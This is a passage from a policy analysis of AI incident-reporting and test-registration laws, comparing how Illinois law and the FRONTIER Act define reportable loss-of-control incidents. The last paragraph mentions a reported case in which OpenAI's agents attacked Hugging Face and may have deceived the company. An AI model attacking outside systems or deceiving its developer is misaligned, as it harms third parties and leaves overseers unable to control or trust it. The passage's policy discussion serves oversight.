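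Ordinary reporting should improve quality a little, mostly by making developers more candid about tests they already run. Registration should improve it more. Its benefit has been measured in another field, though only by comparing trials from before and after registration was introduced. A developer could still register a weak test and report the results accurately.

Of the three outcomes, reporting helps government oversight most, because officials get information without having to find an evaluator or wait for an audit. The evidence consists of documented cases, including New York City's, where the law required that documents be made public but did not require that they be sent to the department that enforced it. A reporting law therefore needs officials who read the reports and look for missing ones.

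A duty to report also needs a broad enough definition of what to report. Under the Illinois definition, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI would probably not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, unless officials decided that the agents had deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control of a frontier model, and would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report the attack.
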